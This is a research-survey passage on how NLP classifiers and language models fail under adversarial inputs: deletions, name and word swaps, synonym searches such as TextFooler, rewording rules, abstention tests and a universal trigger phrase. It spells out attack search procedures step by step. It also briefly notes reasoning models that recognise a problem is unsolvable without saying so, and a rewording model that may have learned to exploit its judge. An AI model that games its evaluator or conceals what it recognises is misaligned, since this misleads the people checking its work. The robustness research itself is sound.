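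Hase and colleagues object that people misunderstand these explanations. People expect importance values to reflect what a model has learned from its data. But the model had no data about inputs of this kind, so its output may depend on its random starting parameters and on settings its designers chose for other reasons. They give the example of a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. If an explanation method replaces a word with a placeholder that never appeared in training, the word's importance depends on the model's arbitrary response to the placeholder.

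To test how much this matters, they trained BERT models on both the original training examples and shortened copies. Each copy kept the correct label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. They then tried many random selections of words from each test example and kept the selection that gave the highest confidence in the model's original prediction.

On SNLI, ordinary models were on average 1.54 points more confident with the best selections than with the full text, while models trained on shortened copies were 15.38 points less confident. Much of the ordinary models' confidence on SNLI fragments therefore seems to come from never having seen fragments in training. A model that has seen many fragments can learn how often each label goes with a given fragment and adjust its confidence.

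On four other datasets, the same training changed the result by less than five points. In those tests, Hase and colleagues kept the question or claim intact and deleted words only from the document. A few words of a document can be enough to answer a question, so high confidence on these shortened inputs is easier to justify.

The objection is strongest for inputs like "did". It is weaker for "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", which still looks much like a normal question even though removing "Broncos" made it unanswerable. Real users also leave out words by accident, so a model should handle such questions. A person can still answer some questions after the first deletion, such as the QuickBooks example without "contest". Feng and colleagues don't report how often the first deletion removes necessary information.

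Random starting parameters are also unlikely to explain most of the SNLI results, since a second model with a different architecture usually made the same prediction on Feng and colleagues' shortened inputs.

### Input reduction as an explanation method

Some researchers use input reduction to find the words most important to a model's prediction, although Feng and colleagues' results call that use into question. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to judge the sentiment towards a particular thing in a review, such as the dumplings in "I love their dumplings". To explain the model's errors, they ran input reduction and treated the remaining words as the most important. They never deleted the words naming the thing under review, which preserved some of the context.

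Rietzler and colleagues acknowledge that this method works only if the model's confidence is meaningful on inputs it has not seen. They report that the confidence was good enough in their case, because most of the shortened reviews they discuss made sense to them. The method may suit sentiment better than SQuAD, since a single word such as "love" can be a valid basis for the answer. But shortened reviews that make sense are weak evidence that the model's confidence is meaningful, because the remaining words may be the ones a person would choose even if the model relied on something else in the full sentence.

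### Language models with missing information

Current language models can write that a question is unclear, so the lack of a suitable label is a less convincing explanation for them. Researchers also measure these models' confidence differently. Many ask the model to state its confidence as a number, while others ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The 2026 tests described below remove information or add doubtful premises, but they don't directly repeat input reduction because they don't search for meaningless inputs that produce confident answers.

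*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) has the closest design, but it shortens the SQuAD passage instead of the question. Van Buuren asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. For 41 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with the passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it. One was "What does AFC stand for?" The passage is about the Super Bowl, so the correct answer is "American Football Conference", but without the passage the model's most common answer was "Asian Football Confederation". That is a sensible answer to the question alone, so consistent answers don't always show that the model failed to notice missing information.

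Van Buuren also analysed 148 questions on which the passage made a large difference. Without the passage, accuracy on these fell to 5%, while confidence was still 52%. He concludes that confidence stays too high, but it must have fallen from near 100%, because he had selected questions on which the model's answers almost never varied when given the full passage. He also limited replies to three words, which left little room to explain that the passage was missing.

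Entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread, followed the loss of accuracy somewhat more closely than confidence did. Across all the questions, it explained at most 5.7 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions. They added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" but left the questions unchanged. GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% correctly with or without the warnings, and its stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy. The other models were less well calibrated. But since no information was missing, the models had no strong reason to become less confident after a warning.

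In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models differed greatly in how often they chose this option, and some kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. This is better evidence of overconfidence, because every other option was wrong. But the question contained as much information as before, so a model that could identify the removed answer might reasonably have rejected the new option as false.

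Stated confidence can be uninformative even on ordinary questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The model also confidently answered questions based on false premises instead of declining. If a model reports near-certainty on every question, its high confidence on a defective question doesn't show how it processed that question.

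*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be correct. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the confidence measure. When a user proposed the same options, the average was still above 100%, at about 135% to 243%. Softmax cannot explain this kind of overconfidence, because it doesn't constrain the numbers a model generates in separate replies.

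## Changing what the question asks

One passage in SQuAD 2.0 describes a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline, after which the Spanish renamed the fort San Mateo. A large version of BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 to either answer a question or abstain, was given the question "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" It correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. Welbl and colleagues then used a search to change the question to "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" The passage doesn't answer this question, but the model still answered "San Mateo", and the probability rose to 0.99.

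Unlike the fragments that input reduction often produces, the Oppenheimer question is complete, if strange, and the model should have abstained.

### How the search works

Welbl and colleagues used two perturbation spaces. In the first, the search replaces a name, date or similar expression with another of the same type, so that "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes a question about monks in Las Vegas. In the second, it replaces a single word with another of the same part of speech, so that "patronized" becomes "betrayed". They collected the replacements from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0's training set, averaging 5,126 expressions per type and 2,337 words per part of speech. They left out articles, prepositions and some other classes because replacing these often changed little or produced a badly formed question.

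Most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which Jia and Liang saw as an obstacle to automatic rewording but which helps this search.

The search succeeds if it finds an altered question x′ for which

P(y | x′) > P(y | x),

where x is the original question and y is the model's answer to it. This excludes cases where the model keeps its answer but becomes less confident, which might be a partly sensible response. But there is no minimum increase, so a rise from 0.998 to 0.999 counts. The condition also doesn't quite guarantee that the answer stays the same. In one of their examples the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.40, and at such low values another answer could in principle have overtaken it.

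The algorithm is a beam search of width b that maximises Δ = P(y | x′) − P(y | x). In each round it tries up to η randomly chosen replacements for each question in the beam. It stops as soon as any Δ is above zero, or after ρ rounds if none is.

The search runs the model at most b × ρ × η times per question. Welbl and colleagues used b = 5, so the limit is 160 runs for one round with 32 candidates and 7,680 for six rounds with 256 candidates. They ran the model on every candidate instead of estimating the effect from gradients, so the search needs only the model's probabilities.

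They also searched through existing questions instead of altering one. This rarely worked, but it produced one extreme case. When asked about the religion of the Normans, the model answered "Catholic orthodoxy" with a probability of 0.78. Given the same passage and the question "IP and AM are most commonly defined by what type of proof system?", it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.84.

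### How often the search succeeded

Welbl and colleagues attacked BERT Large on questions from SQuAD 2.0's development set, where it scored 76.5 F1. They skipped questions the model had declined to answer. Replacing words succeeded on more than 60% of the rest with one round and 32 candidates, and on up to 95% with larger budgets.

Replacing names succeeded less often, 34% of the time at the smallest budget and 54.7% with six rounds and 256 candidates. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the same kind of search succeeded on at most 37.3% of questions against a smaller BERT model. That model scored only 54.8 F1, so a less accurate model isn't always more vulnerable, although the two datasets are hard to compare.

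A successful search means that the model failed to react properly to at least one replacement out of possibly thousands, not that it usually ignores names. If it usually ignored them, replacing a name would raise or lower the probability more or less at random, and 32 attempts would almost always include an increase. With 32 attempts, the search failed on about two-thirds of the questions, so the name probably mattered in many of them, unless they contained no name to replace.

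On the original SQuAD, name changes succeeded on 70% of questions at the smallest budget, about twice the rate on SQuAD 2.0. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because a model trained on the original dataset can't abstain, and "San Mateo" may be as good an answer to the Oppenheimer question as any other span. The lower rate on SQuAD 2.0 suggests that training on unanswerable questions helps a model detect such changes.

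### How many of the altered questions were valid

An attack is valid only if the old answer is wrong for the new question. Welbl and colleagues checked this by hand on 100 successful attacks of each kind, all from searches with six rounds and 256 candidates:

| Judgement | Name changes | Word changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 84% | 51% | "When did Tuvalu withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" (originally the United States) |
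| Same answer still correct | 5% | 15% | "every year" in place of "annual" |
| Incoherent | 5% | 24% | "Who built the monks?" |
| Ungrammatical | 6% | 10% | "What would platform lower if there were fewer people?" |

For name changes, the success rate times the share of valid attacks is 0.547 × 0.84, or about 46%. For word changes, using the highest reported success rate, it is 0.95 × 0.51, or about 48%. Word changes therefore seem far more effective than name changes mainly because so many of the word changes are invalid.

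The 46% is an estimate based on a random sample of 100. The true share of valid attacks could easily be anywhere from 76% to 90%, which would put the corrected rate between about 41% and 49%. The search also stops at its first successful attack, and the calculation assumes that if this attack is invalid, the question has no valid one. Welbl and colleagues report that there were often several successful attacks, so the true rate could be higher.

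However, some of their labels seem generous. They counted a question about Jacksonville's "hottest recorded atm" as valid, although a person might not understand it. Excluding such cases would lower the rate.

A person might also assume that whoever asked about Oppenheimer had mixed up the names, and answer "San Mateo". That could justify the answer, but not the higher confidence. The Tuvalu question shows a more practical risk because it sounds reasonable. Someone who asked it without knowing the history would get a date for an event that the passage doesn't say happened.

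### Which questions were vulnerable

The model was less confident in its original answers to vulnerable questions. Those answers had an average probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% for questions that survived the attack. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because a probability of 0.99 has little room to rise.

The model was also less accurate on vulnerable questions, with an exact match of 56.4%, compared with 73.0% on the whole development set. The search doesn't require the original answer to be correct, so some successes started from an answer that was already wrong. The whole set includes questions that the search skipped because the model abstained, so if the model was usually right to abstain, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference.

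Questions starting with "What" were less likely to be vulnerable, making up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the others. Welbl and colleagues suggest that this is because "What" doesn't reveal the type of answer. A model can often answer a "Where" question by picking the only place in the passage, without using the other words, but it needs more of the question to answer a "What" question. Questions that named countries, cities or other political regions were especially vulnerable, possibly because such names have similar embeddings, which makes them hard for a model to tell apart.

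Welbl and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, and succeeded on 34.5% of its questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT. When they searched against BERT on the questions where the attack on RoBERTa had succeeded, they succeeded on 90.7%. But only 17.5% of the altered questions found with RoBERTa also raised BERT's probability for its original answer. The two models therefore tend to be vulnerable on the same questions, but usually to different replacements. The 17.5% may understate how often BERT failed, since BERT could have kept its original answer with a slightly lower probability.

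### Different images with the same prediction

Image classifiers can be even more undersensitive. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) created images of quite different things for which a network gave exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

They call such images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the prediction stays the same when the right class changes. The more familiar kind reveals oversensitivity, with the prediction changing even though the right class doesn't.

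One image can be an example of both. Suppose a network calls a picture of a dog a cat. Its prediction differs from the one it made for a correctly classified dog picture, although both pictures show dogs. It is also the same as its prediction for a correctly classified cat picture, although the animals are different.

To find these images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can also run backwards, from output to input. Unlike an ordinary network, it discards no information about the input. It uses 1,000 of its final numbers as class scores and ignores the rest when it chooses a class. The researchers took the class scores from one image and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network classified it exactly like the first. They got nearly the same result on an ordinary network by using gradients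 to search for such images.

Their explanation concerns the training objective. Write z for the class scores, r for the remaining numbers, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a network that discards nothing, the information that an image x contains about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; r) + I(y; z | r).

The first part, I(y; r), is the information about the label in the numbers that the network does not use for classification, and the second is what the class scores add to it. Ordinary training increases I(y; z), because the class scores must predict the label, but it has no term that reduces I(y; r). A few features are often enough to predict the training labels, so the network can fit them without using the others. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore propose an extra training term that reduces I(y; r). The total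 depends only on the data, so reducing the first part raises the second.

They illustrated the problem with an artificial task in which a network had to tell which of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 10, a point was on. The network was 100% accurate, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They attribute this to excessive invariance rather than a lack of training data.

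The same reasoning could explain the Fort Caroline failure. If a passage mentions only one renaming, a model can find the new name without checking what the question says was renamed. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that a model will get wrong if it skips this check, but they can cover only a small share of the possible replacements.

Training against oversensitivity may make undersensitivity worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that image classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary classifiers.

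### Proving that no deletion raises confidence

When a search finds nothing, a failure may still exist somewhere it didn't look. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, a separate study with the same first author, tried to prove for individual inputs that no failure exists. They studied natural language inference and required that

P(y | x′) ≤ P(y | x)

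for every x′ that results from deleting words from the premise. Checking each deletion separately soon becomes impossible, since a premise of 20 words has more than a million shortened versions.

Instead, they used interval bound propagation. This method calculates lower and upper limits for each number inside the network that cover all the deletions, and carries these limits through to the output. For example, if one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 3, the first minus the second must lie between −2 and 2. The result is an upper limit on the probability of the original answer. If this limit is no higher than the probability the model gives that answer on the full input, the requirement holds for every possible deletion.

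The limits are often too wide. In the example, perhaps no single deletion produces both a 2 and a 0, so the difference never reaches 2. The method can therefore fail to prove a requirement that the model meets.

The researchers tested a small model that labelled 77.22% of SNLI examples correctly. The model was both correct and proven to meet the requirement on only 2.83% of all examples. A beam search found no violation for 3.36%, but it may have missed some, so the true share lies between those two figures. When the researchers trained a model to satisfy the proof, the verified share rose to 18.36% and accuracy fell slightly, to 75.51%. On MNLI, a similar but more varied dataset, the verified share rose from 7.77% to 17.44%, but accuracy fell much further, from 60.00% to 44.95%.

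They also trained a model on the worst deletions that a beam search could find. Afterwards, the beam search found no violation for 23.76% of SNLI examples, but they could prove the requirement for only 5.48%. To see which figure was more accurate, they checked every deletion on sequences of up to 12 tokens. The requirement held for 31.90% of these short examples. The beam search had found no violation for 32.14%, while the proof method had verified only 5.13%. The search was therefore almost exactly right on short inputs, and the proof method verified too few examples because its limits were too wide. The search might miss more violations on longer inputs, where it covers a much smaller share of the deletions.

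The proof method is much faster, however. It took 3 seconds for 300 examples, compared with 505 seconds for the beam search.

Failing this requirement isn't always a fault. The researchers acknowledge that removing a word like "somewhat" could reasonably make a model more confident. In one of their examples, the premise is "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis is "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy." Deleting some of the premise raised the model's confidence in entailment from 86.4% to 91.9%, which may be harmless if the words that matter are still there. Another result is harder to excuse. For 20% of SNLI examples, their beam search could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence.

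They considered the method a step towards verifying larger models such as BERT, but expected difficulties because the limits become wider with each layer.

### Unanswerable questions for language models

Researchers usually use fixed sets of unanswerable questions to test whether a language model abstains or asks for the missing information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, into *AbstentionBench*, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", where the answer depends on the dog's unstated weight. For some of the mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted all the text before the final question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that each dataset also contains answerable questions, so a model that always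 abstains can't score well overall.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found an average drop in abstention of 24%. Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length made its answers to answerable questions more accurate, but didn't make it abstain more often on unanswerable ones.

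These results depend on a language model that decided which replies counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human judgments only 88% of the time. An instruction describing when to abstain improved the results, so some failures may reflect what the models assumed the user wanted.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a more precise definition of the problem. A question has a missing premise if the full set of premises leads to exactly one answer, but no longer does once one premise is gone. They removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the problems had become unsolvable. In another set, they attached the question from one arithmetic problem to the text of another, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. The table shows how often some of the models pointed out the problem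 and declined to answer or asked for more information:

| Model | Question from another problem | One number missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 98.3% | 44.0% |
| s1.1 32B (a reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5) | 57.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.3% | 16.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 99.0% | 55.7% |

Of these changes, attaching another problem's question is the most like replacing Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer, and most of the models usually noticed it. They were much worse at noticing a missing number, probably because the problem still looks normal. The results for o1 show that reasoning models aren't necessarily worse at this.

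DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on problems with a missing number, compared with 1,226 on the originals. When Fan and colleagues asked it only "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. They found that reasoning models often noticed the missing information early but continued, guessing what the user might have meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in their answers.

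*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures these two steps separately, scoring how often the model's reasoning mentions the missing information and how often the model abstains once it has done so. We can't separate the steps using BERT's answers to altered questions, because BERT could answer "San Mateo" whether it missed the change of name or detected it and still preferred that answer.

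Abstaining isn't always the best reply, either. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts replies to 274 problems with missing premises into five kinds. A model may invent the missing fact without saying so, state an assumption, decline to answer, give an answer that depends on the missing value, or ask for that value. The paper rates a question or a conditional answer above a plain refusal. For the dog, a model could reply "5 mg for every kilogram she weighs", which is correct and useful.

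Deleting facts from mathematics problems also covers only a narrow range of missing information and may leave traces that make the altered problems recognisable, limitations that *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data.

More recent models have not clearly solved the problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better with unanswerable questions, while a model with 3 billion parameters could compete with much larger ones after being trained to handle them. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The largest increases were 11.1 points for OpenAI's Astra and 10.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the increases for the other six models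 were not statistically significant.

The same test shows why a model's abstention rate can be misleading by itself. Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions even when the correct option was available, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2%. Astra would look far better on a test with only unanswerable questions, but much of its advantage would come from abstaining more often in general. The small increases in abstention after the correct option was removed are also partly due to models not knowing the correct answer, since they then can't tell that it is missing.

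All of these tests use fixed sets of questions, so they don't measure the worst case that a search could find. Suppose a model wrongly keeps its old answer for 1% of the altered versions of a question. Testing one randomly chosen version would reveal this 1% of the time, while searching through 300 versions would reveal it about 95% of the time if the versions were independent. They aren't independent, because a model that handles one replacement well will probably handle similar ones too. Even so, GPT-4o's 96.3% on mismatched questions doesn't rule out a much higher failure rate under a search like the one against BERT.

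Such a search wouldn't need the model's probabilities. It could replace names until the model gave its old answer to a question that the passage no longer answers, but it would have less guidance than the search against BERT had.

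## Rewording the input without changing its meaning

In 2018 a version of BiDAF correctly answered "How long is the Rhine?" with "1,230 km". When the question ended in two question marks, it answered "more than 1,050,000". This is oversensitivity, the opposite of the Fort Caroline failure.

A search that rewords text to find such failures must keep the meaning the same. Jia and Liang avoided this problem by adding a sentence instead of rewording the text. Later researchers tried to automate the rewording, and then had to check whether it had preserved the meaning.

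### Rules that reword many questions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used machine translation. Their program translates a sentence x into Portuguese and French and then back into English, which gives a probability P(x′ | x) for every possible rewording x′. A sentence with many good rewordings divides its probability among them, so these values are not comparable between sentences. The program therefore divides by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

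S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

If the original comes back with a probability of 0.2 and a rewording with 0.05, the rewording scores 0.25. The researchers count a rewording as equivalent if it scores at least 0.0008, a threshold they set using crowdworkers' judgments.

The search then looks for changes that cause errors on many inputs:

1. Reword each input that the model gets right, and keep the equivalent rewordings that change its answer.
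2. Turn each of these into candidate rules. "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" could give the rule "What" → "Which", or the narrower "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]".
3. Discard a rule unless at least 90% of the sentences it produces count as equivalent. "What" → "Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
4. Build a small set of rules, each time adding the one that causes the most new failures. Closer rewordings count for more.
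5. Show the rules to people, who reject any that change the meaning.

The researchers applied this to BiDAF on SQuAD, to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, and to a classifier of film reviews. The last column shows the share of all correct predictions that became wrong:

| Task | Rule | Example of a changed prediction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | "?" → "??" | Length of the Rhine | 3% |
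| SQuAD | "What is" → "What's" | "What's the NASUWT?": "Trade unions" became "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
| Pictures | "Who is" → "Who's", and similar | "Who's holding the baby?": "Woman" became "Man" | 3.3% |
| Pictures | "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]" | "Which color is the jet?": "Gray" became "White" | 3.9% |
| Pictures | "color" → "colour" | Colour of a tray: "Pink" became "Green" | 2.2% |
| Reviews | "is" → "was" | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive became negative | 4% |

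These shares include inputs that a rule can't change. Only some questions contain the word "color", so the failure rate among those is probably much higher than 2.2%. But the count leaves out wrong answers that a rule corrects, so overall accuracy may fall by less than the shares in the table.

The picture model probably has trouble with "Which" because its training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the trouble with "colour" comes from American training data.

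They also asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write up to ten rules of their own. These rules changed 3.0% of the correct answers about pictures, while the search's rules that the same people accepted changed 14.2%. But the participants accepted an average of only 8.69 of the 20 picture rules they saw, although all 20 had passed the automatic filter. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", and another changed "are" to "is".

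The picture model looks much more fragile when the search can pick a different rewording for each question. In a test on 100 questions, crowdworkers saw up to five rewordings per question that had changed the model's answer and chose the one closest to the original. Other people judged the chosen rewording equivalent to the original in 45% of the trials.

### A search through synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, developed a widely used search of this second kind, TextFooler, which replaces words one at a time. It needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients:

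1. Rank the words by leave-one-out importance, using the probability of the correct label, and skip common ones such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and find up to 50 near neighbours in a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech, and any that change the embedding of the whole sentence too much.
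4. Run the model with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and move on to the next word.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5% of the words, running the model about 60 times per example. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. Much of the drop depends on the ranking in step 1. When the program replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on SNLI fell only to 59.2%.

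Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered texts from each of these two tasks. People rated how similar each altered text was to the original, from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), and the average was 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. They gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI sentences.

The correct label may have changed in the other 15% of the SNLI examples. In one case the researchers describe, the premise is about a kid in a red hat running, and the search changes the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The premise doesn't mention the kid's sex, so a model that switches from entailment to neutral is right.

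### Whether the meaning survives

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average rating was 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree" and 5 means "strongly agree". Changes made by GeneticAttack, an older synonym search, averaged 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, but a person might also have judged the new version negative.

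The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9 and between whole sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. With these limits, the same search against BERT rarely succeeded:

| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's limits | Success with stricter limits | Average meaning rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
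| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – |

Most of the published success therefore depended on swaps that the stricter limits exclude. The limit on word similarity matters most. Removing it raises success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raises it only to 5.8%.

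Loose limits had also distorted a comparison between methods. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack. Under the same strict limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often on MR (12.0% against 10.6%), but it needed over 160 times as many runs of the model.

The stricter figures are only a rough count of the valid attacks, because a high similarity limit rejects some good synonyms and an average rating of about 4 still allows some bad ones. But valid attacks do exist. Under the strict limits, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's prediction.

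Other human checks gave similar results. For every attack in *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, people rated how well the changes preserved meaning at 2.11 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. The best evidence that valid attacks are common comes from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), in which people could see a sentiment model's response while they changed words. They found many substitutions that kept the meaning and still fooled the model.

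Automatic searches are prone to invalid results because changing the meaning of the input is one of the easiest ways to change a good model's answer. Suppose 1,000 candidates pass the filter, and 50 of them change the meaning. If the model changes its answer on 90% of those 50 and on 1% of the genuine synonyms, the search finds 45 invalid successes and about 10 valid ones. Roughly four in five successes are then invalid, even though 95% of the candidates that passed the filter kept the meaning.

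TextFooler can be partly defended because a test of a sentiment classifier only needs the sentiment to stay the same, not the exact meaning. Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" changes the criticism slightly, but the review is still negative. This may explain why people agreed on 92% of the labels in one study but doubted that the meaning was preserved in another.

The defence is weaker for reading comprehension, where one word can decide the answer. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) replaced a quarter of the words in SQuAD passages with their nearest neighbours in embedding space, which in one passage turned "microscopic conservative forces" into "insects conservative troops". People judged that the meaning survived in only 65% of the sampled passages. When a program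 paraphrased whole sentences instead, they judged that it survived in 83%, and the paraphrases caused few extra errors.

The same researchers then found the five words in each passage that mattered most to the model and stopped the program from using them. This lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55 on 1,000 questions. In their example, the question is who led the Broncos "with 105 receptions", but the paraphrase leaves out the 105 receptions. Part of the drop may therefore come from passages that lost information needed to answer the question.

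### Edits that people really make

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models using edits that people had made to Wikipedia articles, without searching for edits that caused errors. They compared each revision of an article with the one before it and collected the paragraphs that an editor had modified. When a test passage matched the older version of a paragraph, they replaced it with the newer one. They left the questions unchanged and kept only those whose reference answers still appeared in the new passage.

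Many of these edits correct the style, but others add information, update facts or vandalise the article. The test therefore measures whether a model can still find the answer after someone has edited the page, which is broader than handling paraphrases.

The study covered 42 models. Sixteen fine-tuned ones, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on SQuAD and between 0.4% and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. On 85 passages, at least two of these models answered incorrectly before the edit and correctly after it.

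The 234 questions mentioned earlier are one of two harder sets, which include only questions where edits had misled fine-tuned models. DeBERTa-large, which had lost 0.5% on the ordinary SQuAD set, lost 15.2% on these questions. The edits came from the same source, so the difference is due to how the questions were selected. On the other harder set, from SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o's score fell from 80.09% to 75.11%. The score of Falcon 7B, the least robust of the language models on that set, fell from 32.81% to 23.53%.

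Seven other datasets give a less selective picture of language models. Thirteen openly available models lost an average of 3.9% of their score on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and 22.2% on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. The DROP figure is uncertain because an edit could change a number needed for the calculation while the old answer still appears somewhere in the passage, and the human check of validity covered only SQuAD 2.0. Wu and colleagues also warn that the language models may have seen the test data in training. If the models remembered the original passages, some of the decline would come from losing that advantage.

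### The usual wording and the worst one

A model can do well on ordinary edits and still fail under a search, because the two tests measure different things. Let p(r) be how often people would use the wording r for a particular question, and let e(r) be 1 if the model gets that wording wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

typical error = Σ p(r) × e(r), and worst-case error = max e(r),

where both run over all wordings with the same meaning. If one wording in a thousand fails and people use them all equally often, the typical error is 0.1% but the worst-case error is 1.

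The typical error rate shows how often a model will misread its users. The worst case matters when someone is trying to cause a failure, such as a spammer who rewrites a message until a filter accepts it. It also matters to a researcher testing whether a model's answer depends only on the meaning of the input, since one valid counterexample shows that it doesn't. The measured worst-case rate depends on the number of attempts, as with AddSent.

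In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reword factual questions, rewarding it when the new wording kept the meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. The questions had no passage, and the test used only those the target model had first answered correctly. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, GPT-5 failed on 9.91% of these questions with one rewording, and on 26.04% for at least one of five rewordings. If the five results were independent, the second figure would be about 41% (1 − (1 − 0.0991)⁵), so the failures must cluster on certain questions.

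Even the 9.91% isn't a typical error rate, because the program had learned to write difficult rewordings. Ordinary paraphrases can also lower accuracy, at least for small models. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), they lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models on school science questions by 6 to 10 percentage points. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually answer paraphrased questions more consistently, though not perfectly.

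GPT-5's results also depend on another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. Yu and colleagues used the same judge in training, so their program earned a reward whenever it made a change in meaning that DeepSeek-V3 missed and the answer came out wrong. The program may have learned to do this, in which case some of the 26.04% are the judge's errors rather than GPT-5's.

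## Phrases that cause errors on any input

A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of words, or parts of words, that tends to make a model err on many different inputs. The rewording rules of Ribeiro and colleagues are similar, but a rule such as changing "color" to "colour" only affects questions that contain "color", whereas a trigger can be added to the front of any input. Wallace and colleagues tested a classifier that labelled 86.2% of positive film reviews correctly. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of every review reduced this to 29.1%.

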